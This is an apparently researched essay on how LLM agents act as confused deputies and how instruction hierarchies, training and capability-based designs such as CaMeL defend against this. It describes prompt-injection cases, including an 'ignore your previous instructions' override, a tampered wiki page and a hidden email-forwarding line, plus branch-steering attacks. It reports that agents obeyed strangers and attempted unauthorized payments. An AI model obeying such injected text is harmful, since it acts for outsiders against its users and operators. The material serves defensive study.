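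The post argues that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. This is plausible for famous accounts, such as the old White House account that was among those taken, but less convincing for ordinary ones, where an impostor's request looks like any other request for help.

Its proposed remedy is a check, outside the model, that the logged-in user owns the account. That is right for most account changes, but it suits recovery poorly because people who need to recover an account often cannot log in. The system then needs other evidence, such as a code sent to an address already on file. Software should verify that evidence before changing the address, and should not accept anything written in the chat as a substitute.

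### Tool calls without a model

In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported flaws in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel that could let tool calls run without any involvement from the model. Researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented the flaws together at the Black Hat security conference under the name CoreBreak. The runtime normally executes calls that the model has written. In these products, it could accept a tool call, or an approval for one, from another source and act on it without verifying that the model had requested it.

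| Product | Who could supply the call or approval | Authority used | What the runtime accepted | What it did not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for agents | A remote caller with a valid login | The agent's tools | A message that already contained a tool call | Whether the model had written the call |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, approval step | Someone able to alter the agent's session history | The agent's tools | A record that appeared to show a person's approval | Whether the approval matched the original call and its arguments |
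| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumed sessions | A user who submitted a function call as their own message | The agent's registered tools | The format of the message | Whether the user or the model had written the call |
| Vercel's packages for running coding agents | Untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox | Tools on the host computer, such as those for secrets and deployments | A process that resembled an approved helper | Whether the call matched one the model had made |

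In these cases the runtime is the deputy, because it holds the credentials or can reach the tools. Mellafe Zuvic argues that checking a call's format does not authorize it, and this applies even when no model has been misled. If the model never reads the request, a system prompt that forbids a dangerous action can't help, and neither can training the model to resist malicious text.

AWS now rejects tool calls that a caller supplies in a message. Google now compares an approval with the tool and arguments recorded in the session, and no longer accepts function calls written by users. Vercel now requires a one-time authorization for the exact tool name and input that the model produced. These fixes ensure that the call came from the model or that a person approved that particular call, but not that the model was acting for the right party. If the invoice email led the model to request a payment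 to a stranger's account, Vercel's new check would let the call through because the model produced it.

AWS left a similar shortcut in Strands, an open-source library for building agents. Ingber and Ivgi say that the managed service is built on it. In June the maintainers closed a proposed change that would have removed the shortcut, without merging it, and The Hacker News found the code still there on August 5. According to the researchers, AWS regards the behaviour as the customer's responsibility. It added a documentation page that tells developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can shape. This makes the developer, rather than the runtime, responsible for protecting a Strands application, and the developer may not know that a message can act as a command.

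### How far the disclosures generalise

In most of these cases, the system already held better evidence about the request. Discord had a permanent ID for the person using the owner's name, and Google's session history held the original call that a forged approval should have matched. But the software didn't check the request against this evidence before acting. It relied on something easier to imitate, such as a display name or the format of a message. The case of Ash's constitution is harder to fix this way, because Ash's memory contained a link to the rules but no reliable record of who could edit them.

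The published disclosures don't show how common such gaps are. AWS, Google and Vercel confirmed their flaws by fixing them and publishing advisories. But security researchers choose which products to examine and report the ones they manage to break, so three successes are weak evidence about products that nobody examined. Ingber and Ivgi also had reason to present their findings as one pattern, whereas The Hacker News stresses that the flaws had different causes and conditions. Exploiting the AWS flaw took a remote request with a login, while exploiting Vercel's required getting code into the sandbox first.

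Severity scores are an incomplete guide to risk. Google's approval flaw received 9.3 out of 10, but an attacker could exploit it only by altering the session history, and gained nothing if the agent had no sensitive tools. Steinberger reports that OpenClaw received 1,142 security advisories, 99 of them marked critical, and argues that the label often ignores whether anyone uses the vulnerable configuration. He maintains OpenClaw, so he has an interest in making this argument, and it does not apply to Google's flaw, which Ingber and Ivgi say affected the default configuration.

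It is also unclear from the advisories for AWS, Google and Vercel whether anyone used these flaws against a live system before the fixes. The post about the Instagram attack reports thousands of victims, but it is an opinion piece by a writer outside Meta, who reconstructs the faulty code instead of quoting it and describes it only as "something like" what Meta shipped. The reconstruction is enough to explain how a missing check could produce the attack, but it doesn't establish why the check did not run.

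## Can a model be taught whose instructions count?

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* tended to satisfy whoever pressed them hardest, which the paper attributes to their having no reliable representation of whom they served. Developers try to give models one by writing down which parties may instruct a model and whose instructions win in a conflict, then training the model to apply those rules in every conversation. This puts the decision about whose request counts inside the model, which can take the meaning of the text into account.

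### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. The first version appeared in 2024 and the current one dates from 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers decide what their applications do within those limits, and users decide what the model works on as far as the other two allow. A "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, and is therefore the operator.

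In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out the full hierarchy. The last column gives examples of how it applies to the invoice assistant.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself, which nobody can override | Never help anyone build a biological weapon |
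| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A rule for users below a certain age |
| Developer | The operator | "Pay suppliers only from the main account" |
| User | The person giving the task | "Pay this week's invoices" |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, which context alone can override | A preferred tone |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, files, images and the model's own earlier messages | The stranger's email |

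To decide which instructions apply, the model starts with those in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it. The model then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one, that a later message of the same rank replaces, or that look like mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. The bot should refuse, because the operator authorized it to offer only deals from a catalogue.

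OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-ranked text influence how it interprets higher-ranked rules. This covers plain commands, moral appeals ("thousands will die") and clever arguments about what the rules really mean.

### Instructions inside other people's text

The bottom row of the table matters most for confused deputies. OpenAI wants the model to treat an instruction in a tool result or quoted passage as information about that text. The invoice assistant may learn from the stranger's email that someone wants money sent to a new account, but it should not treat the request as an order.

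A higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to text the model reads during a task, and users often do this without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature, for example, expects it to follow the project's README file. The model must therefore judge each instruction it finds. OpenAI tells it to ignore instructions unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and clearly say so. It should also consider the source, trusting a file of agent instructions in the current project folder more than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page not at all.

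One of OpenAI's examples shows why a model can't rely on rank alone. A user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The user delegated authority to the page, so a model that considered only rank would obey. OpenAI expects the model to notice that the instructions contradict normal security practice and to check with the user.

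In the other example, a user pastes an article about productivity into a message without quotation marks. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. Because the line is in the user's message, it has the same authority as the user's instructions. The model has to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, and whether the user meant the instruction.

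The October 2025 order has no separate rank for other agents. A sub-agent's reply that arrives as a tool result has no authority. A model that delegates work must keep every sub-agent within the limits the user agreed to and pass on any later request to stop. thezvi reports that the new version also tells the model not to bypass a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

The 2026 revision makes manipulation by third parties one of three main sources of risk. In the old text, it was only one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the rule on limiting side effects has moved to user level, so a user can explicitly override it, and that OpenAI has added clearer guidance on authorization. A new section also covers how the model should use context and memory to understand what people want, which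 makes the origin of a memory more important. The agent Ash, for instance, kept a link in its memory to rules that a stranger could edit.

### Anthropic's looser order

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should usually trust them in roughly that order, but this is not a strict hierarchy. Users have some protections that operators cannot remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some trust.

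No other person or input in a conversation is a principal, including documents, search results and tool results. Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information to weigh when deciding what its principals would want. So the two companies agree on how a model should treat the stranger's email.

Anthropic's guidance on other agents is more explicit. An AI system can be a principal if it fills the role of operator or user. When Claude directs sub-agents, it is their operator or user, and it should treat whatever they send back as information. If another agent relays an approval it has no power to grant, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval. So in the invoice case, if a summarising agent said the bookkeeper had approved a payment, that would not count as the bookkeeper's approval.

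According to thezvi, the main difference is that OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. The contrast is weaker for untrusted text, where OpenAI also relies on context and common sense. OpenAI announced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it wrote that it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. OpenAI's finer ranking makes a model's behaviour easier to check against the rules, while Anthropic's approach leaves a model more room to handle unusual cases but also leaves strangers more room to persuade it.

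### What a ranking leaves open

A ranking helps only if the messages are labeled correctly. In OpenAI's format, the application sets each message's role, not the model. The user role is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and developers may insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. If the invoice software pasted incoming emails into the user's message as plain text, the stranger's request would have the bookkeeper's rank. The model might still spot the request, as in the example of the pasted article, but it would be making up for an error in the software. Ash had a similar problem on Discord, where it accepted a false display name and then obeyed the person using it.

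The ranking also leaves out what a particular user is allowed to do. When the warehouse clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the request has user rank, so the chain of command favours paying unless the operator has forbidden it. The operator could add a rule that only the bookkeeper may order payments, but the model would then need reliable evidence of who is typing.

Surapani and colleagues separate these questions with two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. They argue that an authorization decision needs both, because an agent needs permission to use a tool such as an inbox, and the inbox is also a source of untrusted text. A model that has learned to rank messages has a rough version of the second graph, but the clerk's case depends on the first.

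The invoice email raises a further difficulty because the assistant must copy the amount, and often the account number, from somebody else's text to pay a genuine invoice. A model can follow the rule that the email is only information and still pay the wrong account because it accepts that information as true. OpenAI seems to have had such cases in mind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in the new Spec where the model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop over the bank details. That instruction helps the invoice assistant more than the ranking does.

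### Training on conflicting instructions

Models don't follow rules just because they are written down, so *instruction-hierarchy training* gives them examples in which messages of different rank conflict and rewards them for following the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked text when it agreed with the higher-ranked instructions, and to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when the two conflicted.

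OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), published in March, describes a newer set of training tasks called IH-Challenge. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely by rewarding it. Each task has four steps:

1. A higher-ranked message sets a simple condition, such as answering only "Yes" or "No".
2. A lower-ranked message tries to make the model break the condition.
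3. The model writes a reply.
4. A short program checks whether the reply meets the condition, and this check determines the reward.

The tasks are simple because a model might fail a hard one only for lack of ability, and a second model acting as judge could reward the wrong answer. OpenAI also had to keep the model from learning to refuse nearly everything, since a refusal seldom breaks a rule. It therefore mixed the tasks so that no single trick earns a high reward on all of them.

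OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Mini model on these tasks and called it GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer instruction against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System instruction against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust, a public test, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
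| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

If the scores are pass rates, failures in conflicts between system and user fell from 16 to 5 in 100. The gains also appeared on tests that OpenAI had not used for training, so the model learned more than how to answer "Yes" or "No". OpenAI lists the last four rows under the heading "No capability regressions", but both measures of how much people or judges liked the replies fell. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores.

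The table covers only conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, an operator and a user. An outsider's text in a tool result is closer to the confused deputy problem, and OpenAI tested this with two sets of prompt injections, the academic benchmark CyberSecEval 2 and an internal collection of attacks like one it had demonstrated on an older version of Atlas, its web browser. GPT-5 Mini-R resisted both sets better, and the internal one substantially better. The attacks in the internal collection don't change in response to the model, however. Adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their text after seeing how a defence responds, has still defeated model-level defences.

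Another limit of the training tasks is that the lower-ranked message always openly contradicts the higher one. The stranger's email contradicts nothing the bookkeeper wrote, because she asked the assistant to pay invoices and the email looks like part of one. In the March post, OpenAI puts tool results at the bottom of a single ranking and lets the model follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher ones. The Spec is stricter and gives tool results no authority unless someone delegates it. A model that learned only to resolve open conflicts could pass the IH-Challenge tasks and still act on the email.

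### Twenty-seven models and a reworded attack

Mellafe Zuvic tested what he calls task-aligned injections, in which the malicious text presents the dangerous action as a step needed to finish the user's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* summarises his tests of 27 models, and his companion manuscript gives the full data. The 15 flagship models attempted an unauthorized action at a mean rate of 0.189. For the 12 cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume agent traffic, the mean was 0.603, about 3.2 times as high.

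An attempt counted when the model issued an unauthorized tool call or produced an exact marker string that a script could recognise. The tools ran in a sandbox that blocked any real effect, so the rates measure how often preventing harm would have depended on later checks, not how often theft succeeded.

Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence intervals for the two means, and the averages hide wide differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never attempted the action, while GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the cheaper group, attempted it every time. Some flagships were high outliers too. With 15 models in that group, one that always complied would contribute 0.067 to the mean, about a third of the total. The gap between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but I would not use the ratio of 3.2 to predict how any particular model will behave. The sweep also doesn't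 show that instruction-hierarchy training caused the difference, because flagship models differ from cheaper ones in many other ways.

His separate comparison of wordings is more revealing. He asked for the same dangerous action crudely and then as part of the user's task. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action when asked crudely, but did so in 57 per cent of cases when it was presented as part of the task. Mistral Large went from 3 to 46 per cent, and GLM-4.7 from 28 to 100 per cent. For all three, the lower bound of the confidence interval for the increase was above 30 percentage points. These runs used one author's scenarios, each a single turn long.

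A model that decided by source would have ignored both wordings, since both came from an outsider. These models apparently reacted to how suspicious the request looked, like the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which refused obvious attacks but granted requests that sounded harmless. In Spanish, however, Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, attempted the action less often under the task-aligned wording, although Mellafe Zuvic suspects that formatting or the model's limited skill may explain this.

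His payment tests resemble the invoice example. He modelled the wording on business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted business contact. GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini each tried to make the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate, his check outside the model, blocked them.

### Judgement without a guarantee

The best argument for training is that some decisions depend on what a text means. A list of permissions can't detect that a wiki page's security advice is absurd. A list of approved suppliers would let through a false invoice in an approved supplier's name, but a model might detect that the company had ordered nothing and check with the bookkeeper. Training also helps before anyone has written a policy for a tool, and it leaves fewer bad attempts for later checks to catch.

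OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that successive models have broadly improved at following the Spec and explains why they still fall short. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision.

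These admissions matter more for security than for ordinary quality because an attacker chooses the inputs. If a certain type of email fools a model 19 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, a stranger who sends five has a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, but the attacker can also learn from the failures. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that current models lack a fixed boundary between instructions and data. More training could lower the 19 per cent a great deal, but it cannot supply that boundary.

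A trained model also leaves no record of whose instructions it decided to follow. If the invoice assistant pays the stranger, the log will show the call and the account number, but not whether the model treated the payment as the bookkeeper's instruction or the email's, or whether it distinguished between them at all. Hardy's compiler had the same gap, since its request to open a file did not state which authority it relied on. The company could ask the model for an explanation, but that would be more generated text, with no guarantee that it matched what caused the payment. OpenAI also hides some models' reasoning from developers, except perhaps in summary. Surapani and colleagues want a person to be able to trace every consequential action to someone who authorized it, and to contest it afterwards, but this log would give the bookkeeper little basis for contesting the payment.

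The October 2025 Spec offers a partial remedy by having the model and the user agree on a scope before a long task. OpenAI suggests storing this scope as a structured record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. It compares the approach to least privilege and capability-based security, and wants the platform to be able to validate and enforce the record. Ordinary software could then reject a payment above the agreed maximum, regardless of how the model had ranked the messages it read. A payment below the maximum would still go through, and the record would not show whose request had prompted it.

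## What would it mean to build an agent on capabilities?

A software-enforced spending limit reduces how much the stranger's email can cost the company, but the agent still pays using the company's general permission to pay anyone. Hardy's remedy removes that permission. Each request carries its own authority, as references to the objects it concerns, and the deputy has no other authority to misuse. An agent built this way would get its references only from the user's request, not from the text it reads.

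### Seven properties

Access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a resource and how permissions change hands. Textbooks often present them as two ways of storing one table, the access matrix, which leaves out these differences and records only who may do what at one moment. The matrix has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the allowed operations in the cells. An access list keeps a column with the resource, while a capability system keeps a row with the program. Many people have concluded from this that the two designs are equivalent, which Miller and colleagues call a myth.

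The comparison uses seven properties to distinguish the designs. It also tests a popular picture of capabilities as keys, which people can copy and carry on a ring. In the table's last column, a capability is a reference to an object, and using it means sending that object a message.

| Property | Question | Access lists | Keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Does referring to a resource always bring the authority to use it? | No | No | Yes |
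| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can a running program start others with their own, separate authority? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Does each program manage the authority it holds, instead of an owner editing each resource's list? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority | Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
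| E. Composability of authorities | Can a resource itself hold authority and act on it? | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Must one program have access to another before passing it authority? | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can programs create new resources that the system then protects? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Least privilege depends on properties B and G, because a system can't limit the authority of one run of a program unless it treats that run as separate from the others. Properties A and D are the ones relevant to confused deputies.

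### How the two properties would have stopped the compiler

A system has no ambient authority (property D) if a program must choose which authority to use each time it acts. On such a system, Hardy's compiler would open the debugging file with a key from the customer, and that key would not open BILL. Tymshare's "switch hats" call was a rough version of this, because it let the compiler choose an authority before naming a file.

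A compiler can be safe if it can choose which authority to use, but its programmer can still get that choice wrong. Miller and colleagues describe someone who tries every key on the ring at a locked door. A compiler that did the same would open BILL with its own key and overwrite the billing records. They suggest labelling each key with its purpose on receipt.

Under "no designation without authority" (property A), the compiler doesn't have to choose which authority to use. With keys, a customer can name "(SYSX)BILL" without having the key to it, so the compiler receives the name and the key separately and has to match them. Under property A, the two arrive together or not at all, so a customer who may not write to BILL cannot refer to it. Property A also implies property D, since anyone who must include the authority in a request has already selected it. Miller and colleagues conclude that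 the common kind of confused deputy, in which a malicious party designates a resource it may not use, "simply cannot occur" under property A.

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) applies the idea to a desktop computer. When someone opens a document in Word today, the operating system gives Word the file's name, and Word opens the file using the user's full permissions, so it could also open any other file the user owns. In the capability version, Word starts with no access to anything. The user picks a file in the usual dialog, and the operating system opens that one file and gives Word the handle. The user's click now grants access to the file as well as naming it.

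### A capability to pay one supplier

A language model produces only text, and anyone who sees text can copy it. If a capability were a secret string in the model's input, a hostile email might get the model to repeat it to a stranger. Miller and colleagues answer a similar objection to older systems, whose critics assumed that capabilities were strings of bits and would spread as easily as data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. An agent can do this if the software around the model holds the references and shows the model only labels, such as "payee 1". The label works only within that run, and writing "payee 9" has no effect if there are eight payees.

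In the invoice example, the bookkeeper might open an invoice from a supplier, Harbour Paper, in the accounting software and ask the assistant to pay it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a capability for a single task should specify. The software could fill in that list as follows.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Resource | Harbour Paper's entry in the company's supplier register |
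| Operation | One payment |
| Value bound | At most $2,000 |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. |
| Delegation | The assistant may not pass it on |
| Approval | The bookkeeper confirms any amount above $1,500 |

The assistant now has a payment tool that takes only one input, the amount. When the stranger's email arrives with a new account number, the model may treat it as genuine, but no tool accepts an account number. Reading the email doesn't give the assistant a capability to pay that account either. Habitat Chronicles lists three ways to obtain a capability: creating the resource, receiving the capability from someone who holds it, or having it from the start.

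The design also stops the warehouse clerk, because the clerk has no payment capability to include in a request and the assistant has no standing permission of its own to use instead. Checking the user's permissions stopped the clerk but not the stranger.

A payment service behind the reference still has to hold the company's bank credential. That service is also a deputy, but it is a short program that accepts one reference and one number, so a programmer can inspect it.

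The bookkeeper can also revoke the assistant's access. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of linked objects, a forwarder that passes messages to the resource and a switch that turns the forwarder off. The bookkeeper's software would give the assistant the forwarder and keep the switch. If the assistant had given the forwarder to another agent, the switch would cut off that agent too.

Mellafe Zuvic's list of approved suppliers gives weaker protection than capabilities, because it allows a payment to any supplier on the list, even one the bookkeeper didn't ask to pay. With either approach, someone has to edit the supplier register when a supplier really changes its bank account.

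A request to "pay this week's invoices" is harder, because it names no supplier. The software could attach a capability for every supplier with an open purchase order, perhaps forty of them. Or a language model could translate the bookkeeper's words into capabilities. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends turning such requests into a policy that a person can review, and calls for research on detecting ambiguity in the process. The translating model must not have read the inbox, or the stranger could influence the permissions.

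### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which separates tool use from the processing of untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with one model that receives the user's instructions and can use tools, and a second that processes untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the second model's answer in a named variable. The first model can tell the software to use the variable but never sees what it contains.

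CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is Google DeepMind's 2025 system based on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, both extend it. For a single agent, it works as follows:

1. A planner, the model that sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
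2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reader, a model without tools, which returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its *sources*, meaning where it came from, and its *readers*, meaning who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

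A simplified plan for the Harbour Paper invoice would be:

```
inbox  = read_inbox("invoices")
amount = reader("What total does Harbour Paper bill?", inbox, Number)
pay(supplier("Harbour Paper"), amount)
```

The planner writes all three lines before anyone opens the inbox. If the stranger's email says to make a second payment, the text reaches only the reader, which can return only a number. The supplier's name is tagged as coming from the bookkeeper's request, and the amount as coming from the inbox. A policy could accept an amount from the inbox but require the payee to come from the user. CaMeL has a similar policy for passwords, which allows a change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

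Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that every tool call follows a program determined in advance by the user's instruction and other trusted information. In a small test, they planted an instruction in public data that told a database agent to query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence, but the planner never sees the planted text, so the result doesn't depend on a model's ability to ignore planted instructions.

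CaMeL also keeps the record that a trained model lacks. Its plan shows which payments followed from the bookkeeper's request, and its tags show where each argument came from.

CaMeL's tags are confusingly called "capabilities". A tag describes a value, while a capability in Hardy's sense grants the right to use a resource. CaMeL's interpreter has access to the tools throughout, and a policy decides whether each call may proceed. This makes CaMeL closer to per-call authorization with provenance than to a system with property A. The two ideas combine well. For example, if the payment tool accepted only supplier references, no one would need to write a policy about account numbers.

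The guarantee depends on the user's request being free of malicious text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan offers no protection against malicious text in the user's own prompt, so if a bookkeeper pastes a supplier's email into her request, the planner reads any instructions hidden in it. The guarantee can also fail when one agent's output becomes another agent's request, even if both run CaMeL.

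### Letting the compiler do the checking

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes writing the plan in a small, purpose-built language instead of Python. Python lets a program change the types of its values as it runs, jump elsewhere when an error occurs and inspect its own code, which makes it hard to establish in advance where information can go.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing language, Scala, and capabilities in Hardy's sense. Its system, TACIT, also drops the assumption that the planner is clean and treats the agent's model as a possible attacker. The agent acts by writing Scala programs. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses, and if code tries to use one it doesn't have, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

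The main example is an agent that summarises changes in confidential contracts. The contracts arrive inside a wrapper, and only functions that hold no capabilities may work on the contents. A function that wrote the text to a file or sent it over the network would not compile. Capabilities can also expire. A program may receive access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access afterwards.

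Odersky and colleagues report that agents wrote code of this kind with no significant loss in task performance. They accept that hostile text can still influence the agent, and aim only to prevent actions that its capabilities don't allow.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, just before each call runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of states, with arrows for the steps that can follow each one. A model checker, a program that explores every path through the diagram, then tests the plan against rules about the order of events. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and writes a new plan.

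One of their rules, for a team that handles security incidents, requires every ticket to reach a conclusion:

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

The invoice assistant could use a similar rule. An email that falsely reports an invoice as withdrawn can make an assistant skip a genuine payment without any forbidden call, so a check on each call has nothing to reject. A rule about the whole run could require that each invoice end in a payment or a report to the bookkeeper:

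Always(received(invoice) ⇒ Eventually(paid(invoice) ∨ reported(invoice)))

The model checker would reject a plan that could drop an invoice silently. An email could still push an invoice onto the "reported" path, but the bookkeeper would then see it.

Nikolaou and colleagues took one safe plan for handling a security alert and wrote seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what the extra check adds but gives little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

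On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies before execution. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can open a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. Both systems blocked the plan on 17 of them, and on another 22 the plan passed but did not do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes that any of them may go either way, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

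### Can a deputy with only capabilities still go wrong?

Miller and colleagues' claim that confused deputies "cannot occur" in a strict capability system covers a party who designates a resource it may not use. Some descriptions of capabilities go further and suggest that such a system leaves no confused deputies at all. *Beyond Proof of Possession* puts the limit of the protection at a single call. In a run with many steps, the program may hold several unrelated authorities at once, and it can use one of them for a request that had nothing to do with that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* makes the underlying point that possessing a token lets a program use it but does not tie that use to the request that caused it.

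The assistant with forty supplier capabilities is in this position. If its model reads the inbox and then decides whom to pay, a false email can persuade it to pay Northgate Print instead of Harbour Paper. Both are real suppliers, and the assistant holds a valid capability for each. Miller and colleagues' advice to label each capability with its purpose works for a compiler, because the programmer can write "use this one for debugging output" into the code. A language model receives the label as text alongside the email, so a contradictory email can still lead it to disregard the label.

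Odersky and colleagues reason that a harmful injection must either send private data somewhere it should not go or trigger something outside the agent's capabilities. The payment to Northgate does neither. The code for it would compile, because the assistant is allowed to pay Northgate, and the company would still lose the money if nothing was due. An attacker gains only if one of the forty suppliers is in on the fraud, so the capabilities prevent the easiest theft, but they don't ensure that the assistant makes the payment the bookkeeper wanted.

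Keeping the email away from the planner helps with this, but the email can still determine which of the planner's branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner decides in advance how to handle contingencies, such as a cookie notice appearing. In the demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The model that looks at the screen reported a notice, the agent clicked it as planned, and the click led to the attacker's website. The paper calls this *branch steering*, and every step of it is on the approved plan.

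Longer plans give an attacker more branches to target. Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for plans on AgentDojo. They left out CaMeL's data policies, which makes their tests a worst case. They also argue that such policies would be hard to write for computer tasks, because "click at this point on the screen" has no fixed meaning. The same click might log a user in or delete a file. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code, and using a second model to verify the first model's reading of the screen. A fake notice that also appears in the page's code defeats the first check, and small changes to an image's pixels can undermine the second.

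*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the web requests and tool calls that an agent's clicks produce, because these, unlike the clicks, have a definite meaning. A gap remains when the request leaves out something the user cares about. If a shop's checkout request lists only the items, the system has to read the price from the screen, where it may mistake a price in an advertisement or customer review for the shop's.

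An attacker can also steer an agent that handles invoices. A reasonable plan might be to skip an invoice if the email marks it as a duplicate, and otherwise pay the amount on the purchase order. The payee and amount come from the company's records and carry trusted tags, but the email decides whether the payment happens. Tags that follow only the data would miss this. The interpreter could also tag everything inside a branch with the source of the condition, but a strict policy would then block the payment every time. Rajani and colleagues called this kind of attack implicit designation, and it remains possible under a fixed plan wherever a condition depends on untrusted text.

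### Filling in the blanks

Untrusted text also supplies arguments to tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant's plan fixes the tool and the recipient, so a malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the message.

The amount on an invoice has the same weakness, but a simple ban doesn't suit it. One rule that Nikolaou and colleagues list forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. It would block the planned payment to Harbour Paper, because the amount comes from the supplier's email. The $2,000 limit is a compromise that lets the email set the amount within a range the company can tolerate.

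Some residual risks can usefully be compared with what a sender could achieve without trickery. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds invoices in a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can then do no more than get a malicious file treated as an invoice, which they could also have done by submitting a real one.

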